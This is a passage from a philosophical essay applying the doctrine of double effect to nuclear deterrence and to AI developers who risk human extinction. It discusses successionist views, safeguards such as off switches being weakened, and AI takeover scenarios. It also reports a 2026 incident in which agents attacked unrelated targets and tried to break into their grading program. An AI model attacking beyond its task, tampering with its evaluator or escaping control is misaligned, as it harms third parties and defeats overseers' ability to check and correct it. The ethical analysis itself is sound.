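A *conditional intention* is an intention to do something if a stated condition comes about, as in a sincere threat. The philosopher Gregory Kavka discussed such intentions in a 1978 essay that became the first chapter of his book *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence*. Suppose I intend to kill my neighbour if he insults me again, and he doesn't. Kavka thinks my intention makes me about as wicked as someone who was insulted and did kill. This judgment rests on what he calls the Wrongful Intentions Principle, that it is wrong to form an intention to do what one knows to be wrong.

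Kavka thought nuclear deterrence might be an exception. He imagined a nation that could prevent a nuclear attack only by really intending to retaliate, because spies or leaks would expose a bluff. The intention would very likely prevent the attack, and an enormous amount would be at stake. But if the attack came anyway, retaliation would be plainly wrong, because it would kill many millions of innocent civilians, and the fallout and dust might destroy the human race.

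His first paradox is that this nation would be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to carry out. His second is that a rational and morally good leader could not form that intention. She knows she would have conclusive reasons not to retaliate when the time came, so she cannot sincerely intend to retaliate without becoming less rational or less good.

Kavka's explanation is that deterrent intentions are unusual. People normally intend to do something because they want to do it or want what it leads to. A deterrer adopts her intention so that the occasion for acting on it never arises, and she may have no desire to act on it. Kavka concludes that in adopting it she does not desire evil as an end or a means. He thinks even an absolutist who forbids only acts could agree that she may adopt it, because adopting it carries only a small risk of doing the forbidden act.

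Someone who believes in double effect will find that proviso hard to accept, because she thinks intention largely determines what kind of act a person performs. She can also reply that people may intend to do things they have no desire to do, as when a surgeon intends an amputation but regrets it.

### The Catholic case against deterrence

Catholic authorities were uneasy about nuclear weapons but did not reject deterrence outright. John Paul II said in 1982 that deterrence could still be judged acceptable as a step towards disarmament. The US bishops gave it "strictly conditional moral acceptance" in a 1983 pastoral letter. Critics called the letter inconsistent because the bishops' own limits on killing the innocent seemed to rule out any defence that might work.

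The theologian Germain Grisez thought that this kind of compromise was impossible. In *The Moral Implications of a Nuclear Deterrent*, Grisez (1982) objected to the intent to kill, not to the weapons being deadly, nuclear or a deterrent. The United States was threatening to inflict unacceptable damage on the Soviet Union, for example by killing a quarter of its population. Grisez compared this to a terrorist with a bomb who is ready to kill himself and others if he does not get his way. The terrorist hopes that nobody will die, but he is morally a murderer already, because he is willing to kill and his condition only limits when he will do it.

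Some people replied that citizens of an aggressor state share its guilt. Grisez answered that the threat covered small children and the elderly. In *Nuclear Intentions*, Gerald Dworkin pointed out that fallout or a nuclear winter would also harm people in other countries, who are noncombatants on any view. The point is even clearer for a threat of extinction, which necessarily includes innocent people.

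Grisez developed the argument at length with Boyle and the legal philosopher John Finnis in *Nuclear Deterrence, Morality and Realism* (1987). They had good reasons not to rest their case on the simpler argument that deterrence might end in a nuclear holocaust. Giving up the deterrent was risky too. According to a review in The New York Review of Books, they expected a disarmed West to become at best a cautious neighbour of the Soviet Union, like Finland, and at worst to share the fate of Poland. Someone who argued from risk would have to show that one set of dangers outweighed the other, and Grisez denied that there was any common scale for comparing them.

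Their argument from intention does not require comparing the consequences of deterrence and disarmament. They argue that if a government is willing to kill innocent people on some condition, its policy is wrong even if the condition never arises and the policy keeps the peace forever. They said they were not claiming that disarmament would have better consequences.

Jeff McMahan opposed nuclear deterrence but thought the argument against it from wrongful intention was a bad one. In *Deterrence and Deontology*, McMahan (1985) breaks the argument into three claims: that using the weapons would be wrong, that it is wrong to intend, even conditionally, to do what it would be wrong to do, and that credible deterrence requires such an intention. He is scathing about the idea that the intention is wrong because it corrupts those who have it, since this treats Reagan and Thatcher as the victims of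 their own policy, when the people who matter most are those who would die if deterrence failed. He finds it more plausible that the intention is wrong in itself, because someone who intends to kill has committed himself to killing, and only outside circumstances will stop him.

McMahan's remark about the victims also shows that Finnis, Boyle and Grisez gave up objecting to the danger itself. Their argument gives them grounds to reject a perfectly safe deterrent that includes a will to kill, but not an extremely dangerous arrangement that includes no such will. They would need another argument against an arrangement in which false alarms were likely to start a war that nobody was willing to fight.

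Michael Quinlan, a British defence official, offered a different defence. He thought the deaths could be "morally tolerable" because they would be a side effect. Brian Wicker replied that any accurate description of an order to use a nuclear bomb includes killing innocent people. Grisez's answer seems better because it doesn't depend on how we describe the bombing. Even if every missile is aimed at a military base, a government that relies on the enemy's fear of losing millions of people has made their deaths part of its threat.

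### Bluffing and necessity

The most popular answer was that a government could threaten to retaliate without intending to. The French bishops seem to have relied on this in November 1983, when they accepted the threat of mass destruction but held that carrying it out would be sinful. Finnis and his colleagues replied that a president might be bluffing but his submarine crews could not be, because the policy depends on their being prepared to fire when ordered. Grisez allowed that a secret decision never to fire would be to a leader's personal credit, but he thought the public policy would still be murderous. McMahan added that we need some reason to think a government is actually bluffing, not just that it could be, and he saw none in Reagan's case.

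The point about submarine crews is convincing, but it applies only to threats that need crews. A lone builder could hide that his machine is a fake.

Walzer appealed to necessity, arguing that in an extreme emergency, such as the prospect of a Nazi victory, leaders may have to override the ban on killing innocent people. He still held that the crews who bombed German cities had killed unjustly, though "for the sake of justice itself". Finnis and his colleagues replied that if enough good can override the ban, the ban depends on consequences after all. An absolutist has to agree with them. Someone who holds the secular version of double effect could side with Walzer, but his exception is for saving a community. Carrying out a threat to kill everyone would not save one, so the emergency could justify at most making the threat.

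### The third builder

The actual danger is the threatener's means and not a side effect, even if he needs his machine only to *seem* dangerous, because he makes it seem dangerous by making it dangerous. The same answer applies to Bennett's bomber, who has a very similar excuse. He says he needed the civilians only to seem dead, but he made them seem dead by killing them. If a convincing fake would have worked as well as the dangerous machine, the threatener should have built the fake.

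So he intends the danger. But he doesn't intend the deaths, as long as the danger is like that of the rocking boat and comes from a powerful machine he cannot fully control. Nor has he resolved to kill anyone if some condition is met. An absolute prohibition on intended killing therefore does not forbid what he does.

The prohibition on intending death would apply to a ruler who added a trigger that kills everyone if a rival crosses his border. He would then be willing to kill everyone on that condition, and on the argument of Finnis, Boyle and Grisez he would be doing wrong even if no rival ever crossed. Oddly, the forbidden machine might be the safer one. If it never went off by itself and his rivals were almost certain to stay out, the chance of extinction could be far below one in a thousand.

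Even without the trigger, many people will feel that the threatener is much worse than the healer. Quinn's definition supports this judgment, because the threatener uses eight billion people as hostages, and if the machine kills them, they will die from the very danger he was using. On Quinn's view, his act is therefore much harder to justify than hers. He is also a worse person to leave in charge of the machine, since he has a reason to stop engineers from making it completely safe.

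An absolutist could try to forbid what the threatener does by adding a ban on using danger of death as a means. The ban would have to be limited to cases where the endangered people can't avoid the danger. Otherwise it would also cover a householder who puts spikes on top of a high wall, which we don't usually think is wicked. A burglar can avoid the spikes by staying off the wall, but most of the people the threatener endangers can do nothing to avoid the danger.

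### AI accidents as warnings

Some philosophers who worry about AI have considered how a small disaster might prevent a large one. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne discuss several ways humanity could survive very powerful AI. One is a worldwide ban on research that makes AI more capable, and they think accidents are among the most plausible routes to one. In their illustration, an AI system in 2030 could destroy a small city, but a safety technology stops it. Since the city survives, nobody intervenes and research continues. In 2040 a stronger system gets past the old technology and destroys humanity.

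They infer that preventing accidents has a hidden downside, because each accident prevented is a lost chance of a ban. But they don't conclude that we should let any particular accident happen, since its harm may outweigh the increased chance of a ban. They recommend more work on "accident leveraging", which means raising the chance that an accident or near-accident leads to a ban.

Sterri and Skjelbred, in *Automation and Its Discontents*, took this as a proposal to allow accidents and considered it uncomfortably close to terrorism. They doubted that one may make serious harm more likely for the sake of a ban that might never come and might not be needed. In their reply to critics, Cappelen and colleagues said nothing in their proposal supports causing accidents. They also denied that it supports *allowing* accidents in the morally relevant sense, even if it makes accidents more probable.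 In their view, someone allows an accident in that sense mainly when she is ordinarily expected to help and knows she could have prevented it.

Under double effect, it matters more whether the accident is part of someone's plan. A campaigner who merely hopes for a frightening accident may have an ugly hope, but she does not intend the accident, because she does nothing to bring it about. She also does not intend one if she drafts a law to propose after it happens. Road-safety groups can do the same without wanting anybody to crash, and if no accident happens, the draft goes unused.

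The case is different when someone could prevent the accident. Suppose two engineers each know of a flaw that could kill everyone in a city. The first leaves it alone for now because she is busy fixing a worse one. The second leaves it alone *so that* the city's people will die and governments will act. Neither touches the system, but the second intends the deaths as a means. If a colleague repaired the flaw, the second engineer would have to undo the repair or find another flaw for his plan to work. An outsider with the same plan would also intend the deaths, even if nobody expected him to help, so a person can intend an accident without "allowing" it in Cappelen and colleagues' sense.

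Choices about regulation are harder to classify. Cappelen and colleagues suggest that people who take accident leveraging seriously may have reason to prefer laws that hold companies liable for accidents over laws that require a licence, since liability laws are less likely to prevent accidents. A legislator might prefer liability laws because licensing is slow, and merely foresee that there will be more accidents. But if she prefers them because more accidents will happen, then accidents are part of her plan, and the proposal seems to go beyond making use of accidents that would have happened anyway.

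Whether she also intends deaths depends on what she thinks will alarm people. If she thinks a near miss would be enough, she intends only a danger, like the man rocking the boat. If she thinks governments will act only after a city has been destroyed, she intends the deaths, and so does anyone who arranges such an accident. They are then like the terror bomber, who kills some people to change what a government does. An absolutist must forbid this even if the resulting government ban would save eight billion lives.

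The secular version of the doctrine could in principle permit using the danger as a means, but the benefit would have to be much more certain than it is. Sterri and Skjelbred point out that companies could dismiss a small accident as a fixable glitch, that a very large one might come too late, and that the most dangerous systems might give no warning.

Sterri and Skjelbred's own alternative has a similar problem. They propose letting automation put people out of work quickly, so that labour movements demand a ban, and they suggest opposing measures that would ease the hardship. "Workers need to feel the pain to rise to the occasion," they write. They admit that this is ethically dubious but think it better than leveraging accidents, partly because we normally allow firms to replace workers with machines. But a firm that automates to save money would still save it if its former workers all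 found better jobs the next day. Sterri and Skjelbred's strategy would fail in that case, because it relies on the workers' suffering to create demand for a ban. Someone who follows it therefore intends to harm people, even though a prohibition on intended killing doesn't apply because he isn't trying to kill anyone. The permission we give firms doesn't obviously extend to him.

They also observe that a campaigner will find it hard to make convincing use of an accident if she did nothing to prevent it. This gives a practical advantage to the more innocent kind of campaigner, who tries to prevent every accident she can and keeps her draft law for the one she fails to stop.

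## Whether AI developers only foresee the risk

People who build advanced AI have several purposes and care how others see them, unlike the healer, the successionist and the threatener. To compare them with those three builders, we need to know what they are trying to achieve, what danger they expect, and whether that danger would help their plans.

### Stated aims and stated dangers

Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that he works on AI because he thinks it could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, speed up economic growth and revive democracy. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei adds that he began as a biologist and moved into AI in 2014 because he was convinced it would eventually be the best way to speed up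 medical research.

This is close to the healer's purpose, but Amodei also wants to keep authoritarian states from building powerful AI first. He wants Anthropic to make money as well, partly because he thinks a careful company's success will push its competitors to be careful.

In the September essay, he names as dangers losing control of AI systems, their misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and serious economic disruption. In January, Amodei (2026) had written in *The Adolescence of Technology* that it was deeply unclear whether our institutions are mature enough for the power they are about to receive. Semafor wrote that the essay treats disaster as plausible but not inevitable, and listed AI seizing power among the possibilities.

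None of this quite amounts to human extinction, but in May 2023 Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Capital Brief's *AI leaders can’t sell doom and expect applause* reprints the statement.

Some developers have also estimated the risk. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, a supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about superhuman AI, quotes DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, who put the chance of human extinction within a year of roughly human-level AI at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%." Amodei gave 10 to 25% for something going "quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", a broader category than extinction. These are guesses, but a guess is enough for foresight. Both men put the chance of disaster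 far above the healer's one in a thousand.

We should treat developers' stated aims as a starting point and check them against how their plans work. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Anthropic had confidentially filed draft papers for a possible share sale when Amodei called for a slower pace, and that his rival Elon Musk's company xAI had raised $20 billion. People who want investors and public approval will naturally say they are working for cures. Anscombe's complaint about bombers who choose a convenient intention applies to chief executives too.

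### Developers who deny the danger

A developer who sincerely believes that AI could not kill everyone does not foresee that it might. The charge against him is negligence, which means failing to notice a danger that a careful person would have noticed.

In *Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility*, Trusilo and Danks (2024) argue that when other people use civilian AI in war, its developers are responsible for any use they could reasonably have foreseen, even if they did not foresee it. If I throw a rock at your head, I can't escape responsibility for your injury by refusing to recognize what would probably happen.

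The military use of AI is easier to foresee than extinction because it has already happened. Trusilo and Danks describe Palantir's battlefield assistant, which runs on a public language model that nobody seems to have designed for fighting. Because AI has never caused human extinction, a developer who has studied the arguments for that risk and honestly found them weak may be mistaken without being negligent. A developer who never looked at the arguments while competitors were signing warnings is harder to excuse.

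Other people state the danger but may not really believe it. *If Anyone Builds It* quotes someone who, before starting a leading AI company, said that AI will probably end the world but "there will be great companies" in the meantime. The book finds no grief or horror in this remark and suggests that such speakers may never have pictured their friends and their friends' children dead. That may well be right, but they have still foreseen the danger. Similarly, a man who jokes that he is too drunk to drive, and then drives, has foreseen the danger, but by not taking it seriously he has failed to weigh it.

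### Why the deaths look like a side effect

Human extinction would prevent Amodei from curing people and his company from selling its products. If those products did everything he hopes and nobody died, he would have everything he says he wants.

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) compares Altman, deciding whether to release a new model, to a taxi driver who is annoyed that a bridge is opening and offers to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes but has a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Häggström uses the comparison to condemn the developers. He thinks Altman has even more reason to hold back, because far more lives are at stake, nobody knows the odds, and the driver at least asks his passengers. But the comparison also illustrates the difference between foreseeing a risk and intending the harm. The driver is reckless, perhaps unforgivably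 so, but he is trying to get across the bridge, not to kill his passengers.

Bratman's marks of intention also suggest that developers foresee the risk without intending it. Developers employ people to work out how an AI might escape control or help someone make a weapon, but they do so to prevent the harm, whereas the terror bomber works out how to hit the school because he intends to hit it. If one of these employees reported that the danger had vanished, the company would not need to restore it. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Nobody has tested that promise, but the threatener could not make it, because a safe machine would be useless to him.

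Amodei also thinks the risk of disaster is not fixed, but depends on how developers train and test their systems and whether they hold them back when something looks wrong. If so, he is more answerable for the risk than he would be if it were fixed, because he helps decide how large it is. But deciding how large a risk to leave is different from aiming at the harm, just as a surgeon who operates in a hurry may endanger her patient without intending to kill him.

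### Is the dangerous capability itself the means?

Someone who uses a machine to threaten people needs it to be dangerous, and a critic can argue that AI developers need dangerous machines too. Developers want systems that can carry out long plans, find flaws in software and outthink experts. Curing most diseases probably requires such abilities, but they might also enable a system to kill everyone. The critic concludes that developers are trying to build the danger itself, unlike a baker whose van creates a small risk of an accident.

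Developers can intend to build a capable AI without intending the danger it poses. In his case for taking AI risk seriously, Häggström argues that people could soon build machines far better than humans at the skills needed to take over the world, and that such machines may pursue goals of their own unless we make sure their goals fit ours. The danger requires both the skills and the bad goals. Developers need only the skills, and they would take an equally capable system that would never turn against people.

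An earlier case shows the difference. Häggström recalls that the physicists who built the first atomic bomb were not certain that it wouldn't ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them examined the question and found this very unlikely, but they finished their report by calling further work "highly desirable". The test went ahead in July 1945. The physicists wanted a release of energy, and that same energy might have set the air alight. Yet nobody thinks that they were trying to burn the atmosphere. (The people whom the bomb was meant to kill are another matter.)

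A critic might appeal to closeness and say that the power to cure everyone and the power to kill everyone are too close for a developer to intend one without the other. Even if so, a developer can intend a machine to be able to kill without intending it to kill, just as a knife-maker can intend a blade to be sharp enough to kill without intending it to kill anyone.

The objection does apply to some projects. A general who orders an AI system that can shut down a country's hospitals wants the power to do harm, and would send back a harmless version. A company that designs the system for that purpose and sells it to him also wants it to have that power, even if the company cares only about the money.

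Companies that remove people from the work of building AI are a less obvious case. Amodei's main worry in September 2026 was *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build the next generation of AI systems. He thought this could outpace our ability to understand and control them. Suppose a company stops having people review the AI's work because the reviews slow it down. It then intends the absence of human checks as a means to speed, and that absence creates much of the danger. The company is like a racing driver who removes his brakes to save weight. He intends to have no brakes but does not intend to crash, and he would fit weightless brakes if they existed. Like the healer, he counts as foreseeing the harm rather than intending it, but only just. He will find it very hard to show that the extra speed was a proportionate reason for taking the risk.

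### People who welcome replacement

Some people in the field say that they would not mind if AI replaced us. Such remarks can express different attitudes. A person can *predict* extinction without liking it, *accept* it as tolerable for the sake of something else, or *welcome* it because they think it would be good. They *intend* it only if they act in order to bring it about, so a person can welcome extinction without intending it. Similarly, a pilot who bombs a factory might welcome the death of his landlord, who lives beside it, without bombing the factory in order to kill him.

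Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning and a Turing Award winner, is the best-known example. In a 2025 conversation with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that no single authority runs the world, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, that they will not stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. He concluded that "succession to digital intelligence or augmented humans is inevitable."

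This is a prediction about who will hold power. It does not mention anyone's death, and the successors include humans who have improved themselves with technology. Sutton went on to welcome the change, calling it one of the four great stages of the universe and saying we should be proud of it. In *The future of AI*, a talk given in February, Sutton (2026) again urged people to embrace AI with courage and pride.

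He also told Patel that changes should be voluntary rather than imposed on people, which he thought was very important. Killing everyone would be an extreme case of an imposed change. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* describes a talk in which he proposed that humans should not resist the rise of AI. That proposal is harder to reconcile with voluntary change, because people who ought not to resist a change have little choice about it.

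Sutton's harsher remarks, quoted secondhand, concern extinction itself. *If Anyone Builds It* quotes him imagining that AIs take over and "kill us all", and asking whether that would be so bad. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) reports that, when asked about extinction, he said he thought it would be OK if humanity really were holding the universe back from being the best it could be. In both remarks he accepts extinction under a supposition, without describing a plan to cause it.

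Even if Sutton builds AI *in order* to bring about succession, he would not be intending extinction, because a handover that people agree to, with improved humans among the successors, does not require anybody to die. The invented successionist is different because he picked his machine for its chance of killing everyone.

Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, is harder to classify because we know his view through other people's reports. *If Anyone Builds It* quotes the best-known one, which describes a quarrel with Musk. In that account, Page said that humans would merge with machines, that many kinds of intelligence would compete, and that the best would win. When Musk replied that the machines would destroy humanity, Page insisted that his utopia should be pursued and called Musk a "specieist" for favouring humans. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* quotes a Wall Street Journal essay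 in which Page is said to have thought it wrong to restrain digital minds.

*If Anyone Builds It* cites Page's quarrel with Musk as an example of someone finding it acceptable to wipe out humanity as a side effect. That goes a little beyond the evidence, because Page may have thought Musk's forecast was wrong, in which case he wasn't accepting extinction. According to these reports, he welcomed a future of competing minds and perhaps accepted that humans would lose. But even on the harsher reading, he accepted extinction only as a side effect.

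### How many people think this way

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, has tried to estimate how common such views are. According to AI Frontiers, he thinks about 5% of AI professionals believe that AI will be fitter for survival and that we should embrace this and go extinct, as most species eventually do. He thinks about 10% are comfortable with extinction because they believe AI will be morally superior to us and the universe would be better if it replaced us.

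In 2024 Critch estimated that more than 1% of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10%, feel all right about causing extinction for the sake of other goals. He based this on conversations with hundreds of colleagues, many of whom had told him that humanity probably doesn't deserve to survive and should give way to AI. This was not a survey, and he did not describe a random sample or a standard question. Because he is known for worrying about extinction, he may also hear more opinions about it than most people do. His testimony is good evidence that such developers exist, but it doesn't reliably show whether they make up 1% or 10% of the field.

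Critch also uses "successionism" broadly, for anyone who foresees that AI will lead to human extinction in our lifetimes and accepts it. This includes people fixed on a short-term goal, people who care only about their own group, and people who want to punish humanity for what it has done. He compares some of them to tobacco companies. But a tobacco company only foresees the harm its cigarettes cause, and would be happy to sell harmless ones. Under double effect, that differs from intending the harm, as someone does who wants humanity punished and would be disappointed if everyone survived. A single percentage that covers both kinds of people doesn't show how many there are of each.

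### Utilitarians in AI companies

*Suicidal Compassion* argues that the worst danger comes from kinder people. It criticizes total utilitarianism, the view that we should maximize total happiness minus suffering, no matter who experiences it. If AIs can feel, and can produce far more happiness than humans from the same amount of electricity, this view seems to imply that we should give them everything, even if that leaves nothing for us. AI Frontiers maintains that people who lean towards this view hold influential positions at the leading AI companies. It calls their influence an insider threat because they may one day have to choose between human survival and an enormous amount of machine happiness.

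The argument identifies a real implication of utilitarianism. Carl Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom have discussed a compromise that gives such AIs 99.99% of resources and leaves humans with the rest. A utilitarian might point out that humans could live very comfortably on that share. But this doesn't fully answer the argument, because on her view that 0.01% would also produce more happiness if the AIs had it.

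She has a better reply based on uncertainty. AI Frontiers concedes that there is no conclusive proof that AIs feel anything. If they don't, replacing humanity with them would end human happiness and put nothing in its place, and nobody could reverse the mistake. Waiting a few centuries to find out would sacrifice little by comparison if the future is very long. She may also doubt utilitarianism, or follow an ordinary rule against killing because people who believe they have found a justified exception are usually wrong. These are good reasons to keep humans alive, though the argument from uncertainty holds only until somebody settles whether AIs feel anything.

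The evidence about actual people is weaker than the argument about the theory. Some of it concerns who lived together and who married. The essay also treats Critch's 10% as a sign of utilitarian thinking, but those people were said to believe that AI would be *morally superior*, and utilitarians count happiness rather than moral goodness. It quotes the researcher Tom Davidson as writing that a human takeover might be worse than an AI takeover, but fairly notes that he was comparing AI with a single human ruler, not with democracy.

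AI Frontiers also grants that perhaps none of the people it names would endorse extinction, but it warns that some of them might think extinction "a risk worth taking" for the greater good. In one scenario, voters decide to keep humans in charge, and utilitarians release an AI that can take over, because they trust its values more. Under double effect, these people intend to take power away from everyone else, which is itself bad. But if the takeover would work just as well with everyone alive, they do not intend the deaths that may follow.

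An absolutist should worry that a utilitarian has no barrier to aiming at extinction if she ever calculated that it would be for the best. That is a reason to be careful about whom one puts in charge, but it doesn't show that she is aiming at extinction now.

### What a company intends

A company may employ people who want to cure diseases, people who want money and a few who would welcome human extinction. We cannot determine what the company itself intends simply by adding up their wishes.

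*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts possible human extinctions by who intends to kill, which may be states, institutions, individuals, the AI or nobody. In its example of institutional intent, a robotics company at war with governments releases a deadly pathogen and keeps the vaccine to bargain with. In its example where nobody intends the deaths, machines come to do nearly all the world's work, covering farmland with solar panels becomes more profitable than growing food, and most people starve.

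The two companies differ in their plans, whatever their staff privately feel. The robotics company needs people to fear death from its pathogen, while the solar company needs the land but doesn't need anyone to go hungry. So the natural way to identify a company's intention is to ask what its decisions are for. Bratman's tests for individuals can be applied by looking at which problems the company sets its staff to solve and which options it rejects because they would interfere with its plan.

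Suppose that fifty of a company's thousand engineers would be happy for AI to replace humanity. If they write the same code they would have written anyway, their hopes do not change what the company is doing. But if one of them is in charge of safety and rejects a reliable off switch because he thinks humans should not be able to stop their successors, his aim has shaped the machine. If his managers approve his decision only because switches are expensive, they do not share his aim, though they have been careless about whom they trusted. If they approve it for his reason, the company has adopted his aim.

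A single founder can have mixed intentions too. If she wants profit as well as cures, she still does not intend the deaths she risks, because neither aim includes them. But the profit motive may make her a worse judge of the risk, since she will be weighing other people's lives against her own fortune.

Critch and Tsimerman count an extinction as intentional if the killers meant to kill only some people and almost everyone died as a result. They follow a rule in homicide law under which an intent to kill one victim can transfer to others. The doctrine of double effect instead separates intended deaths from those that are only foreseen. Someone who murders a thousand people and foresees that the rest of the world may die as a result has intended a thousand deaths and risked eight billion. An absolutist forbids the act because of the thousand intended deaths, and doesn't need to claim that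 the killer intended the rest.

### When the AI does the killing

An AI might kill people because of goals that no human gave it. Its developers might then compare themselves to a murderer's parents, who did not commit the crime.

Something like this happened on a small scale in July 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that act by themselves over many steps) attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Amodei, the agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and that had nothing to do with their task, and they tried to break into the program that graded their performance. The agents may have intended the attack, if they had intentions at all, but OpenAI did not, since a machine can intend something that its makers do not.

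But another agent's choice does not rule out intention either. A man who hires an assassin intends the death, even though the assassin decides whether to pull the trigger. Likewise, someone who builds an AI *because* he expects it to choose to kill us intends our deaths. The AI's own choice therefore does not settle whether the developer intends the deaths.

It also does less to reduce his responsibility than the comparison with parents suggests. Sutton told Patel that we could choose to regard AIs as our offspring. But a developer, unlike a parent, selects the goals, tests the results on thousands of copies and decides when to release them, or at least tries to. Amodei says that losing control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it. A developer is more like someone who breeds a powerful dog, sees it bite and still leaves the gate open. Trusilo and Danks hold developers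 responsible for foreseeable misuse by other humans, whose choices are surely as free as any machine's.

Developers also have a harder time claiming ignorance after the attack on Hugging Face. Amodei thinks that every company at the frontier should act as if the incident had happened to it. He worries that a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. A developer who had never imagined agents attacking strangers before the summer of 2026 was perhaps negligent, but one who continues now without taking account of the attack is ignoring a warning.

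### Founders, employees, investors and states

Judging by his own writing, Amodei is like the healer but runs a much larger risk. The deaths would not serve his purposes, and he says he would stop if safety proved impossible. In remarks from June 2025 quoted in If Anyone Builds It, Musk said that AI was coming whether or not he took part, and that he would "rather be a participant" than a spectator. He thought it would most likely be good for humanity, but had partly reconciled himself to the possibility that it wouldn't, since he would at least like to be alive to see it. Many of us will find this acceptance of disaster chilling, but he wants to be present and does not need the disaster to happen. A founder would intend extinction, rather than only foresee the risk, if she turned down a safe and equally useful system because it left humans in charge and she wanted them gone. Nothing these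 founders are quoted as saying amounts to that.

Employees have to be judged individually, since one may join to make the systems safer and another for the salary. *If Anyone Builds It* describes an engineer who reasons that someone else would do his job if he quit, so he may as well be paid. His excuse concerns how much difference he makes and does not affect what he intends. He also can't easily plead ignorance. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes how a resignation post by Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, helped bring the debate about extinction to millions of people. An employee who welcomes humanity's replacement by AI but does ordinary work to the usual standard is like the pilot who is pleased about his landlord. But if he secretly weakens a safeguard so that the AI can kill us, he intends the deaths, even if none of his colleagues do.

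An investor wants a return that he can live to spend. He profits from speed that may increase the danger, which gives him a motive to ignore it, but a safer company that grew as fast would suit him at least as well. He therefore merely foresees the risk of extinction, or is negligent if he invests billions in a company without reading what its chief executive has written about the dangers.

Governments are the most likely of the four to do more than foresee the risk. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected Amodei's slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Chinese side dismissed it as a Cold War tactic. A government can win a race without killing its rivals, so one that only wants to be first merely foresees the risk of extinction. But governments also buy weapons and make threats. One that wants its AI to frighten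 other countries intends the danger, as the threatener does. If it also programs the AI to retaliate against their cities, it has a conditional intention to kill innocent people.

In Critch and Tsimerman's scenario for states, governments program red lines into fleets of millions of armed drones. When one side crosses a line, the other's drones attack automatically, which crosses another line, and the fighting spreads until almost everyone is dead. None of these governments wanted humanity to end. If they programmed the drones to strike only soldiers, the civilian deaths were a side effect of a reckless policy. If they programmed the drones to retaliate against civilians, they intended to murder some civilians from the day they installed the program, but only foresaw, or failed to foresee, the deaths of everyone else.

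## Whether an absolute prohibition covers deaths that are only probable

Most AI developers seem to foresee a risk of extinction without aiming at it. An absolutist holds that one may never kill innocent people. She may feel that the developers' lack of intent hardly matters, and that no medical benefit could justify switching on a machine with a one in ten chance of killing everyone. But switching it on will probably not kill anybody, so she has to decide whether her ban on killing also covers acts that only might kill.

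Critics of absolutism have pressed this question for about fifty years. Lee-Stronach's *Morality Under Risk* (2018) begins its history of the debate with Robert Nozick, who raised the problem for natural rights in 1974. The critics' argument counts against any absolute ban, whatever kind of act it forbids, so this section explains the difficulty before discussing intention.

### Certainty, any risk or a threshold

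Huemer (2010) argues in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* that an absolutist has only three possible answers and that all of them are bad.

If she applies the ban only when she is certain that an act will kill, it will rarely apply, because hardly anything is certain. Even a terror bomber could say that it doesn't apply to him and start arguing about consequences, since his bombs might all be duds or the town might have emptied overnight. Huemer concludes that such a ban would be pointless.

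An absolutist could instead forbid every act that has any chance of killing an innocent person. That would rule out driving and even making toast, because a toaster might start a fire that kills a neighbour. Huemer makes the same point about promises. Whatever I do today might break a promise I made years ago and forgot, so if no risk of breaking a promise is acceptable, everything I do is wrong. Extinction makes the problem worse, since nearly every large decision, like the one about the asteroid, has some minute chance of contributing to it.

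Decision theory doesn't help someone who defends an absolute ban. The standard theory multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results, and the obvious way to include an absolute ban is to give a violation a value of minus infinity. Martin Smith's *How to Model Lexical Priority* (2025) gives the example of a doctor with three drugs, each of which would cure a patient's fatal disease but might kill him. The chances of death are 20%, 1% and one in a hundred million. Obviously she should use the last drug. But minus infinity multiplied by any positive probability is still minus infinity, so all three drugs count as equally bad, and no better than certain death. Someone who treats extinction as infinitely bad likewise can't say that a machine with a one-in-a-billion chance of killing everyone is better than one with an even chance.

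That leaves the *threshold view*, on which an absolute prohibition applies once the probability of the forbidden harm passes a fixed level. If the level is 5%, she may weigh a lower risk against the benefits, but she may not take a higher one, whatever the benefits are.

A probability threshold is much closer to how people actually think, but it looks arbitrary. In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney asks how an act could be permissible at 27% and strictly prohibited at 28%, and how we could ever discover that the line was there. Nobody minds that speed limits are arbitrary, because we chose them and could have chosen others. An absolutist doesn't think the wrongness of murder is up to us, so she can't choose the probability at which it begins.

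### The two skiers

*Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Michael Smith and Jackson 2006) raises a worse objection to the threshold view, which would apply even if somebody found the right number. In the story, as Tarsney retells it, you are on a mountain with a rifle. Two skiers are coming down by different routes, and each will set off an avalanche that kills ten people unless you shoot him dead. You believe you may kill someone who is deliberately trying to kill others, but absolutely may not kill someone who endangers them by accident. You can't tell which kind of skier each one is.

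Suppose the threshold is 5% and each of two skiers has a 4% chance of being innocent, independently of the other. You may shoot either one, considered separately, because 4% is under the threshold. But the chance that both are guilty is 0.96 × 0.96, or 92.16%, which leaves a 7.84% chance that at least one is innocent. So you may not shoot both. Changing the threshold doesn't help, because for any threshold between zero and one, there are two risks that are each just under it and together over it.

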